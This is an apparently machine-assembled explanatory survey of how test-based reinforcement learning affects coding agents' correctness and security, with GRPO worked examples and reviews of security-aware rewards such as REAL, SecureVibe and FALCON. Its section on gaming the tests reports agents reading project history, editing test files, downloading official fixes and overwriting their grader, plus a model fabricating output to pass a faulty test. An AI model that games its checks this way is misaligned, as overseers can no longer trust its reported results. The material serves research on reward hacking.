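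Another model then judged whether each test blocked the bad patch. Across four versions of the procedure, it gave 92 positive verdicts. Rajan could check 61 of them by running the test on both the bad patch and the reference patch, and 30 were wrong. In 14 of these errors, the test failed on the reference patch. In the other 16, it passed on both patches, so it did not block the bad one. The three later versions discarded tests that failed on the reference patch before the model judged them, but 16 of the 42 verdicts Rajan could check in those versions (38%) were still wrong. In the first version, the model judged seven of eight hackable tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

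The experiment was small, and Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the tests, is now an old model. Rajan also found that the later versions had loaded the wrong set of bad patches without raising an error, which makes their repair counts less reliable. Running each new test on both patches avoids relying on the judge. With this check, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data.

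### Why the security figures are only a floor

The audits did find security failures. In SWE-smith's data, one passing patch removed two checks from an OAuth token endpoint, which issues credentials for access to a user's account. The endpoint no longer required HTTPS or checked a request's signature method. Without HTTPS encryption, someone listening on the network could steal a credential. In R2E-Gym's data, a patch set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the developer had chosen `wild_domain=False` to prevent this. If the cookie identifies a logged-in user, a less trusted subdomain could receive it.

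Yao and colleagues found similar failures in a DeepSWE task that asked for a new way to store cookies. The official tests checked that the program could import cookies and that it would not send a cookie marked "Secure" over an unencrypted connection, but they never imported a Secure cookie. One patch passed every official test even though it dropped the mark during import, so it would send such cookies without encryption. Another patch sent Secure cookies over `wss`, although the task allowed only HTTPS. This error was less serious because `wss` is also encrypted.

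These cases don't show what share of passing patches are insecure, because none of the audits counted security failures separately. Most wrong fixes have nothing to do with security, so the 6.9% for SWE-smith is not an estimate of insecure patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, with categories such as faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35) but none for security. If the reviewers were right about the cases they described, those cases set a minimum, and the true number of insecure patches is probably higher because an audit can miss some.

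The probe tries only about a dozen inputs, so it may leave out one that triggers the flaw, such as `../other/key`. The audit may also lack a test to confirm a suspected flaw. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 484 false passes in SWE-Gym, another collection of training tasks. That total excludes another 172 patches that two models judged wrong, because no executed test had demonstrated the fault.

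The reference patch may have the same flaw. Suppose the reference for the file-reading task were the insecure `read_user_file`. An audit agent might write a good test for path traversal, but the reference would fail the test, so the audit would discard the test. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and assume that every reference patch meets all the task's requirements. Rajan's comparison would also accept an insecure patch that behaved like this reference.

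Even with a secure reference, the audit may accept a patch that lacks a security check because the task didn't ask for one. Rajan's reviewers examined only differences on cases that the issue describes, and many issues don't mention security. TestJack can enforce an unstated requirement, but not if more than half of the models with passing patches usually ignore it. In that case, it attributes the omission to the task description and does not refute the patch. This rule protects agents from unfair hidden requirements, but the more widely models omit a security check, the less likely the audit is to count the omission. Yao and colleagues recognise that models may skip a clear requirement because test-based rewards give no credit for it.

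## What does a coding agent learn when passing tests is the whole reward?

A wrong or insecure patch that passes its tests inflates a benchmark score once, but in training it has a lasting effect because each update makes rewarded behavior more likely. An agent that omits a containment check and still passes becomes slightly more likely to write similar code. Whether its code grows less secure over many updates depends on what else it tries and how often each kind of attempt passes.

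Much of what agents learn from tests is useful. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model on 2,699 software tasks with an all-or-nothing reward. In one agent program, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%. The agent also became more careful. It reread a file after changing it in 98.1% of runs, up from 73.6%, and looked at an average of 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. An agent that reads more of a project may be more likely to find an existing function for checking paths, but it earns the same reward whether or not it calls that function.

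### Equal rewards for secure and insecure code

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at `read_user_file`, and the training software compares them using GRPO. Five attempts pass the tests but lack the containment check, one passes and has the check, and two fail a test. The average reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433, which gives these advantages:

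| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, insecure | 5 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Passes, secure | 1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Fails a test | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

The update reinforces the secure attempt as strongly as each insecure one, so the five insecure passes together receive five sixths of the positive advantage. If one of the two failing attempts contained a correct containment check and failed for another reason, the update would make its whole text less likely, including the check.

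If all eight attempts pass, the agent learns nothing from the group, even if all eight are insecure. In the run described above, Du and colleagues found that all eight attempts passed or all eight failed in 44.7% of groups during the first pass through the data and 51.4% during the last. The share rose because the agent solved more tasks on all eight attempts. Once the agent solves a task every time, the test reward can no longer change how it does that task, so the reward can't lead it to add a missing check.

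### How indifference becomes pressure

A reward that ignores security can still favor insecure code if secure code passes the tests less often. Suppose the web service lets Alice keep a link in her folder to a folder shared by her team, and an existing test opens a file through that link. The insecure `read_user_file` follows the link and passes. The repaired version detects that the file is outside Alice's folder, refuses the request and fails. An agent could fix this by adding a list of permitted shared folders, but leaving out the check is easier and earns the same reward.

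A simple model shows how such a difference can build up. In each round, multiply the share of each kind of attempt by its pass rate, then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1:

new share = old share × pass rate of this kind / average pass rate

As an invented example, suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are secure at first, and that secure attempts pass the tests 60% of the time while insecure ones pass 70% of the time.

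| Round | Secure share of attempts | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 67.0% |
| 1 | 27% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 17% | 68.3% |
| 10 | 8% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 2% | 69.8% |

Each round multiplies the odds that an attempt is secure by 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. After ten rounds, the secure share has fallen from 30% to about 8%, but developers who watched only the average pass rate would see it rise by two percentage points.

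Training favors secure attempts when they pass more often, which could happen if the attempts that include security checks are also more careful in other respects. Swapping the two pass rates raises the secure share from 30% to 67% in ten rounds, while equal pass rates leave it at 30%. A test that catches the flaw has a much stronger effect. If it cuts the pass rate of insecure attempts to 10%, the secure share reaches 72% after one round and 94% after two.

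GRPO does not reweight attempts in quite this way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a closer approximation by treating training as a kind of natural selection among types of attempt. They divided attempts into good and bad, meaning correct and incorrect, but their derivation uses only how often each group earns a reward. It therefore also applies to secure and insecure attempts. Let *J* be the pass rate of good attempts minus that of bad ones, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of good attempts then exceeds that of bad ones by

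*J* / σ.

In the example with pass rates of 60% and 70%, *J* is −0.10 and σ is about 0.47, so a secure attempt has an average advantage about 0.21 lower than an insecure one. If *p* is the share of bad attempts and η is the learning rate, *p* changes at the rate

−η × (*J* / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)².

The sign of this expression depends only on *J*. The share of bad attempts falls toward zero if *J* is positive, grows toward 100% if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. The last two factors become tiny when either good or bad attempts are rare, so the final stages take much longer than the simple model suggests. To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and added artificial errors to the rewards. The model's accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

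They also found that when several types of attempt earn the same reward and some other attempts fail, the type that was most common at the start eventually displaces the rest. This happens because GRPO can reinforce only the attempts that the agent makes, and the agent makes common types more often. In the group of eight, insecure passes make up 62.5% of attempts, secure passes 12.5% and failures 25%. One update of this model with a step size of 1 changes those shares to about 75%, 11% and 14%. The share of secure passes fell slightly because the update reinforced the more common insecure passes more strongly.

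Training also cannot reinforce a kind of solution that the agent never tries. If the agent never writes a containment check, even a perfect security test gives every attempt the same reward, so there is no successful example to learn from.

This math treats each type of attempt as a separate option with its own adjustable score. In a language model, the same parameters produce every attempt, so reinforcing one type also affects the others. It is also uncertain whether the reward pushes real agents toward secure or insecure code. Researchers need separate pass rates for secure and insecure code to calculate this, and the published SusVibes scores don't provide them.

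### Training on a leaky test suite

In the audit of training tasks, Rajan proposed training one model on weak tests and another on repaired ones. Zhang (2026) ran this experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and success criteria before the results existed.

Zhang trained two groups of five copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, using the same 250 tasks and settings. The first group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, while the second had those replaced with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then scored all ten models on 292 held-out tasks, using the stronger, generated kind of test.

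The models trained on stronger tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. Allowing for chance, Zhang could rule out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points, well below the preregistered limit of 1.5. Both groups improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks. The models trained on weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two groups did not differ measurably in ability.

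The weak tests did reward a lot of wrong code. About 15% of the attempts they rewarded were false passes, meaning that they failed the stronger tests, and this share hardly changed between the first and last quarters of training. Zhang classified all 2,821 false passes and found that 1,342, or 47.6%, were truly wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty test, an invalid input or a time limit. This classification was exploratory, and the share of truly wrong code could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 61%. Two other small models gave 45% and 63%.

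In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every pass was a false pass, so wrong programs received all the positive advantage. The problem was worst on tasks where every passing program Zhang sampled before training was a false pass. On these tasks, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed results contained a correct solution that the update could have reinforced.

Even so, the models did not learn to produce more false passes. Zhang gave the untrained models the same tasks and found that they already made most of the trained models' characteristic errors. The weak tests appear to have rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones. A follow-up with two other models doubled the training to 800 steps and again found no increase in false passes, although for one model the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

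These results fit Rad and colleagues' theory fairly well. The weak tests still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, so *J* was positive, and the theory predicts that wrong programs would not take over. It also predicts that wrong programs would gradually disappear, but Zhang saw them decline in only one of the three models.

Sampling the untrained model predicted which tasks would be prone to false passes during training. Zhang drew 16 solutions to each task from that model and measured the share of passing solutions that failed the stronger tests. On tasks with at least one such failure, 45.9% of the attempts rewarded in training were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false passes.

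The experiment is reassuring about ordinary errors in small models, but it did not measure security. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they wrote short functions rather than changes to a large project. The stronger tests checked for correct results, so code with a path traversal vulnerability could have passed both sets of tests undetected.

Training may also affect missing security checks differently from the errors Zhang studied. On the task that produced the most lasting false passes, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different, so the updates had no single wrong program to reinforce. But code that opens any path a user supplies, without checking it, can recur in thousands of tasks. If it passes the tests every time, the updates have a consistent pattern to reinforce.

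### Random errors and persistent blind spots

Other experiments have found that training can withstand many wrong rewards, but most of them used random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and reversed every test result for some groups of attempts. When they reversed the results for up to 20% of groups, the model's average score on separate problems stayed within one percentage point of the score without errors. The score was about two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. They ran each experiment only a few times, so the true losses could be a few points larger.

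Reversing all the results in a group also reverses the advantages. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage of an attempt is

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*,

where *A* is its correct advantage. At 30%, the average is 0.4*A*, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At 50% the average is zero. Reversing the results of single attempts did more damage than reversing whole groups. When this happened to 10% of attempts, the model's best score was 0.864 instead of 0.900.

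Random errors largely cancel out because a wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time, but a gap in a test suite produces the same error every time. The four original tests accept the insecure `read_user_file` whenever the agent submits it. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments with random errors don't model such persistent gaps.

Systematic errors can do far more harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, had two models add and subtract decimal numbers, and deliberately introduced flaws into the program that checked the answers. The models initially solved about 20% of the problems, and with an accurate checker they reached about 90%. The outcome with a flawed checker depended on the kind of flaw:

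| Flaw in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are roughly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

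The two keywords had different effects because each went with a different way of answering. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it before their usual step-by-step reasoning, which was mostly correct, while those that learned to write "python" imitated a computer program and invented its output.

To measure this, Egashira and colleagues calculated each phrase's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have received from a perfect checker. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start tended to make accuracy collapse if its conditional advantage was negative, or stop rising too early if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually faded away.

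A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. In one comparison, one checker accepted approximate answers on both sides of the correct number, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start, but training with it gave worse results, probably because it taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

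The keywords spread so fast partly because an answer containing the keyword always passed, while other answers at first passed about a fifth of the time. In the simple reweighting model, a behaviour with that advantage would grow from 5% of attempts to 87% in three rounds. Leaving out a security check usually brings a much smaller advantage, because secure code can pass too. The advantage becomes large when the check makes a test fail, as in the shared-folder example.

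Using a perfect checker to set the reward once every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent accuracy from levelling off early, but Egashira and colleagues had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the models still produced the behaviour that fooled the flawed checker and combined it with correct answers.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that an error's structure matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, while the worst results come from false passes that a model can learn to trigger. They put Zhang's experiment in a milder category, in which the errors are systematic but the model doesn't learn to exploit them.

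A missing security check fits neither category well, because an agent can reproduce it easily but it doesn't earn a reward by itself, since the rest of the program still has to work. The studies also give little direct evidence about coding agents. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi write that nobody has yet studied how errors in the checks on an agent's work affect its training, and list this as an open problem.

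### When agents game the tests

The false passes in Zhang's experiment came from programs that looked like honest attempts. An agent can also get the reward without doing the task, for example by looking up the official fix or changing the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming the tests.

Cheating can be common in training unless developers prevent it. Before Du and colleagues added defences to their training system, agents read the project's history, which can contain the fix, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. They edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and downloaded the official fix in 1.9%. The researchers then hid the history, restricted network access, and withheld the tests until the agent had finished.

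*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the technology company Xiaomi on two large models, describes a more elaborate defence. Before training, Xiaomi had another agent search the tasks for ways to cheat, fixed those it found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. During training, a grading model inspected the attempts and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an agent had relied on a leaked or external answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, though the true figure may be higher because the monitoring could have missed some cases.

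These defences don't catch flaws that an agent introduces without cheating. An agent that writes the insecure `read_user_file` hasn't looked up an answer or touched the tests, so even a perfect cheating detector would leave its reward unchanged. A low rate of gaming therefore doesn't show that little of the rewarded code is wrong or insecure.

Gaming can also spread faster than natural false passes, because one successful trick may work on every task and so give a large, consistent advantage in pass rate. In an experiment by Wu and Tang that Gupta and Joshi describe, models could overwrite the program that graded them. Their first tries at this failed and they tried less often, but later they succeeded. One model eventually gamed 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models were most likely to end up gaming when they could earn little reward honestly.

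A model can also learn to game tests before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which involved gaming. Two of the six began to game the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four gamed little or not at all, so the effect depends strongly on the model.

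Telling a coding agent not to game its tests may not be enough to stop it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks increased gaming in four open models that knew how to bypass the tests. Forbidding the gaming delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

### Habits that carry over to other work

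A model that learns to game tests might also act against its developers' intentions well beyond the tasks on which it learned to cheat. Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that learned reward hacking can lead to this kind of broad misalignment. According to Hu and colleagues, that study also found that a model's final answer could look safe when its reasoning did not. A developer who read only the answers could miss the problem.

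The same may not be true of natural false passes. A model that deliberately tampers with a test has information that it is cheating, while one that accidentally omits a containment check may have no sign that anything is wrong. Zhang notes that this difference could matter for wider misalignment, but did not test whether it does. Rewarding insecure code that passes its tests might therefore make an agent careless about security without making it deceptive.

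Xiaomi's report contains some evidence of carelessness in coding agents. When Xiaomi trained agents without its grading model, audits found that they increasingly relaxed validation, suppressed errors and changed settings to suit the evaluation. The grading model checks for cheating and also compares the patches that pass, giving a larger share of the positive advantage to the better ones. Agents trained with it tended to make smaller and more precise changes.

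Relaxed validation can be a security flaw. In the shared-folder example, an agent could make the failing test pass by deleting the containment check or by ignoring the `PermissionError` and opening the file anyway. But the auditors were examining maintainability, and much validation has nothing to do with security, so their findings show that the agents' habits changed but not how many vulnerabilities this caused.

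A direct measurement would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only passing functional tests. Researchers would give both versions the same unseen tasks, run security tests on every patch, and record the share that are secure among both passing and failing attempts. Training changes which tasks the agent can solve, so if they counted only passing attempts, an agent that had begun to solve harder tasks might appear less secure even if its coding habits had not changed.

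The comparison would need about 1,250 independent attempts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the secure share from 30% to 25%. Seven attempts at each of the 186 SusVibes tasks would give 1,302, but attempts at the same task tend to be similar, so researchers would need more tasks.

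## Can security checks added to the reward close the gap?

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models only for passing functional tests and checked the security of their code before and after training. One set of 85 held-out tasks concerned SQL injection, a flaw in which a program pastes a user's text into a database command, letting an attacker add their own commands. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote working code for 55 of these tasks, and 50 of those solutions were secure. After training, it wrote working code for 74 tasks, but only three of those solutions were secure.

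On a broader set of 164 tasks, the same model's working solutions rose from 49 to 128, and 37% of them were secure both before and after training. For a 3-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 39% to 27%. A reward based on tests alone can leave the share of working solutions that are secure unchanged or reduce it substantially. The security checker tends to raise false alarms, so it may overcount insecure solutions, but it applied the same rules to each model before and after training.

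When Yao and colleagues added the security checker's output to the reward, a method they call REAL, the larger model's code worked and passed the security check on 73 of the 85 tasks. Because the same checker supplied both the reward and the score, the result alone can't show whether the code became more secure or only better at passing the check.

Researchers have tried several kinds of check, which rely on different evidence:

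| Added check | Evidence it uses | What training can wrongly reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Code that blocks only those inputs |
| Static analyser | Patterns and data flows in the source code | Code whose flaws match no rule |
| Learned detector | Similarity to labelled examples | Code that resembles the secure examples |
| Model judge | A language model's reading of the source code | Code with a convincing but ineffective defence |
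| Attack probes | The program's behaviour under attacks written for it | Code whose flaws no probe triggers |

### Combining security with test results

A security reward also has to measure whether the code works. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for avoiding detected flaws, and it learned to write comments and empty programs. REAL therefore averages the security verdict, which is 0 or 1, with the share of functional tests passed. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

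Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, use a scale on which security counts only if the code works:

| Program | Average of the two scores | SecureVibe |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 |
| Works but is insecure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is secure but fails every functional test | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Is insecure and fails every functional test | 0 | −0.5 |

With the plain average, a harmless program that does nothing useful scores the same as a working program with a security flaw. SecureVibe's scale removes this incentive. It also gives −0.75 for a patch the grader can't apply and −1 for no valid patch.

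Even this scale can reinforce insecure code. Take the earlier group of eight attempts at `read_user_file`, and suppose a security test now detects the missing containment check. The average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so GRPO gives these advantages:

| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | 1 | 1 | +1.39 |
| Works, insecure | 5 | 0.5 | +0.38 |
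| Fails a functional test | 2 | −0.5 | −1.64 |

The update now reinforces the secure attempt almost four times as strongly as each insecure one, but the five insecure attempts together still receive 58% of the positive advantage. An insecure attempt that passes the functional tests has a positive advantage whenever the group's average reward is below 0.5, which is likely when many attempts fail those tests. If the two failing attempts had passed but been insecure, the average would have been 0.56, and every insecure attempt would have had a negative advantage. So the security part of the reward becomes more effective as the agent gets better at the task.

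### Security tests and the habits of secure agents

To find what separates secure agents from insecure ones, Wang and colleagues first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. The Qwen agent was less than half as likely as the GPT agent to plan for the relevant security risk or test for it. It often stopped once the functional tests passed.

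General attention to security did not help much. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 working solutions, those in which the agent wrote a defence against the relevant flaw were more likely to pass the security tests (correlation 0.47). Planning and testing were more weakly correlated with passing (0.29 and 0.20), and security testing of any kind had a slight negative correlation (−0.19). Agents may do more security testing on harder tasks, so the negative correlation doesn't show that testing causes harm. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled the behaviour, which may have introduced errors.

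The researchers then trained the Qwen model on 1,648 examples of ordinary coding, security-focused coding, identifying likely weaknesses and writing security tests. Next, they used reinforcement learning with the reward above. In a second version, a copy of the model, but not the agent itself, saw hints about the flaw, and training moved the agent's word choices towards the copy's. Hints that only named the type of weakness barely helped, while hints with concrete attack inputs and the expected secure behaviour helped more.

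Training raised the share of BaxBench tasks with working and secure code by up to 6.9 percentage points. On SusVibes, the share with working code rose by up to 13.6 points. The most useful results for a new flaw come from tasks whose CWE types did not appear in training:

| Version of the model | SusVibes: working code (78 tasks) | Of which secure | BaxBench: working code (140 tasks) | Of which secure |
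|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16 | 6 (38%) | 44 | 15 (34%) |
| Trained with the reward | 26 | 12 (46%) | 55 | 25 (45%) |
| Trained with the reward and hints | 30 | 15 (50%) | 56 | 19 (34%) |

The version with hints wrote secure working code for nine more SusVibes tasks than the original model, a gain of 11.5 percentage points. The version without hints gained 7.7 points. Both gains came partly from writing more working code, and at least half of the working solutions still failed the security tests. On BaxBench, the share of working code that was secure did not change with hints.

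The reward was most useful where agents already succeeded fairly often. During training, about 30% of attempts passed both kinds of test on AutoBaxBench, where agents build web applications from scratch, but only 15% did on tasks adapted from real vulnerabilities. For dangerous file uploads, no training attempt succeeded, so the reward had no secure example to reinforce.

### Checks that only read the code

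A static analyser can examine code paths that no test runs. REAL's analyser looks for routes by which unchecked user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database command. It covers 18 types of weakness, and Yao and colleagues designed it to miss few flaws, even if that meant more false alarms. In the insecure `read_user_file`, it could trace the name from the user to `open`. The half-right check is harder because REAL uses simple rules to decide whether code has made an input safe, and the analyser would have to detect that blocking double dots does not make the path safe.

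Other analysers look for dangerous constructs and may find nothing to report. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on programming-contest problems, with this reward:

R = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The security score came from Bandit, which flags risky Python code such as calls to `eval`. In a pilot evaluation of four versions of the model on 20 problems each, Bandit flagged nothing, so every program had a security score of 1. Three of the versions had an average combined reward of 0.40, which is exactly what the security score contributes. Adding the same 0.4 to every attempt doesn't change which attempts score above average. If the programs written during training were equally clean, the model learned nothing from the security score. Contest problems rarely involve passwords, files or other users, so a clean report is little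 evidence of security in those areas.

A learned detector replaces hand-written rules with a model trained on examples of secure and insecure code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 8 billion parameters, built for a method called SecCoderX. Across four collections of labelled code, it detected an average of 81% of the vulnerable programs, but about four in ten of its warnings were false. It was told which type of weakness to look for, which made it more accurate.

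SecCoderX's reward includes no functional tests. To discourage empty programs, it instead compares the length and structure of the new code with those of the code the model wrote before training. Wu and colleagues measured the average functional score, counting insecure programs as zero. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this score rose from 32.5% to 35.8% over two benchmarks, a relative gain of about 10%. On CWEval, which tests both function and security by running the code, the scores of the three models they trained changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points. These changes are small, although two older methods they tested lost far more functionality.

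Source code is also hard for a language model to judge. Le and colleagues, whose paper on counterexample-grounded feedback supplied the SusVibes scores for GPT-5.4, asked GPT-5.2 to judge programs from CWEval with known flaws and known secure behaviour. It was correct in only 61% of cases when it read the source code, and it missed 28% of the insecure ones. A newer model might do better.

Repeated revision makes such errors worse. Suppose a coding agent keeps rewriting an insecure program until the judge approves it, but no rewrite fixes the flaw, and the judge has an independent 28% chance of missing it each time. Within five rounds, the judge would approve about 81% (1 − 0.72⁵) of the insecure programs. The approval rate would rise with each round without any improvement in security. This is a form of reward overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant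 to measure stalls or falls.

### Attacking the program and judging what happened

Le and colleagues tried to make the judgement easier with FALCON, a system that attacks a program and examines what it does. A language model first picks attacks for the functions, methods and classes that the agent changed. For each one it writes probes, usually five to ten. A probe is a short script that calls the code with a hostile input or in a hostile environment and records what happens, but does not specify the correct outcome.

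For `read_user_file`, a probe could place a distinctive marker in `/data/other/key`, request `../other/key` as Alice, and record the reply. The insecure version would return the marker. A probe for the half-right version would have to request `/data/other/key` instead.

A probe can also produce false evidence. It might open the key file itself and print the marker, or replace `read_user_file` with its own function. FALCON therefore checks faithfulness twice. Before the run, it rejects any probe that replaces the code under test or performs the dangerous operation itself. After the run, it examines the execution trace (a record of calls, inputs, outputs and side effects) to confirm that the tested code caused the reported event. In trials on SusVibes, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes.

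The verifier then judges each remaining trace in up to three stages:

1. It reports a violation if the program crashed through a memory error.
2. It applies 21 hand-written detectors, which cover 33 CWE types. The path traversal detector, for example, looks for a marker from outside the permitted folder. If no detector finds a violation, simple rules can clear a harmless trace.
3. A language model judges any trace that is still uncertain, without seeing the source code.

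FALCON labels the program insecure if there is at least one violation. If there is no violation, it labels the program secure when at least one probe passed the faithfulness checks, and "no evidence" when none did.

On CWEval's inputs, the first two stages alone gave the correct verdict 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 judged 88% correctly from traces and 61% from source code. But those inputs were already known to test for the relevant flaws, so the figures don't measure how well FALCON finds attacks. In a separate trial on code written by GPT-5.4, the same model found an apparent violation on 20% of tasks with one probe, 36% with five to ten, and 40% with ten to twenty. The usual number of probes therefore seems to miss some flaws that more probes would find.

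### Reported gains and held-out gains

To compare FALCON with other checks, Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write code for the 119 CWEval tasks and revise it for up to five rounds. Each check gave its own feedback. The researchers then measured the share of programs that passed CWEval's functional and security tests, which none of the checks could use:

| Source of feedback | Rise in programs it judged secure | Rise in programs that passed the held-out tests |
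|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model judging source code | 16.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Tests with expected outputs written by the attacking model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the held-out score rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The model judge approved many more programs, but the number that passed the hidden tests did not rise. Tests written by the attacker did slightly worse, probably because the attacker had to predict the correct output as well as find an attack.

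Model-written tests can work better with more safeguards. SecGent, from Al Mamun and Uddin's *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), also revises code without retraining the model. It retrieves five CWE descriptions that seem relevant to the task, then has a model write one functional and one security test before any code exists. SecGent accepts a revision only if it passes a test that the current code fails and still passes every test that the current code passes.

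On CWEval, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code 81.2% of the time from a plain request and 92.1% with SecGent. The CWE descriptions and SecGent's instructions alone raised the rate to 89.4%, so most of the gain came before any revision. Across five models, SecGent kept 291 revisions. On the benchmark's own tests, 71 of these turned a failing program into a working and secure one, while 11 did the reverse. Of those 71 revisions, 66 repaired a functional failure.

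Some of the 11 failures came from security tests that rewarded unsafe code. One required a program to return ten bytes from a memory area that held five. In another case, a functional test wrongly required a list of a folder's contents to include the folder's own name, and the model added a made-up entry to pass. Al Mamun and Uddin conclude that such tests need further validation before they guide repairs.

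These large gains come from short programs. On SusVibes, where agents change real projects, FALCON raised the share of tasks with working, secure code by 3.2 to 5.0 points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, averaged over three agent programs, the share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. About 71% of its working patches were insecure without FALCON and about 64% with it. SusVibes covers 77 CWE types, more than twice as many as FALCON's detectors cover, which may partly explain why the gains were smaller.

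### Training with FALCON

Le and colleagues also used FALCON as a training reward. They compared it with REAL's static analyser and with SecCodePRM, a learned model that scores code security. In every case, half of the reward came from functional tests and half from security. They trained two models with each reward and measured the share of 164 held-out tasks on which the code passed both functional and security tests:

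| Security part of the reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model steadily earned more of the reward it was trained on. For the smaller model, however, the held-out score eventually fell under both REAL and SecCodePRM even as those rewards kept rising. Le and colleagues interpret this as reward overoptimization. They ran each setting three times, but with only 164 tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance. FALCON's lead over the two older rewards is considerably larger.

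Combining REAL and SecCodePRM brought no benefit, while adding FALCON to either one did, probably because two checks that only read the source code can miss the same flaws. Two checks that each miss 20% of flaws would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same flaws. A check that runs the program is more likely to make different mistakes.

FALCON's training reward is a weaker check than the full system. It omits the third stage's model judge and falls only when one of the first two stages confirms a violation. Results of "uncertain" and "no evidence" both earn the full security reward, so a program that no valid probe attacked scores the same on security as one that resisted every attack. Le and colleagues chose this rule because false alarms would repeatedly penalise correct code and push the model towards over-defensive programs that work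 less well. This is a reasonable compromise for training, but it means a high reward is not evidence that the program was checked.

The probes also stayed the same throughout training. A separate model with 8 billion parameters wrote them once for each task, after reading programs from the untrained model, and the training software reused them to save time. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to resist those particular probes. They also note that the attacks cover only some flaws, that people have to design the detectors, and that running the probes takes more resources than reading the code.

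### Strengthening the tests themselves

Developers can also improve the existing test suite. In an adversarial loop, an attacker model writes wrong patches that pass the suite, and a defender model writes tests to catch them. If the attacker submitted the half-right `read_user_file`, the defender could add a test for `/data/other/key`, and the attacker would look for another gap. Rajan's audit showed that models often write faulty repair tests, so the reference patch must pass each new test and the wrong patch must fail it.

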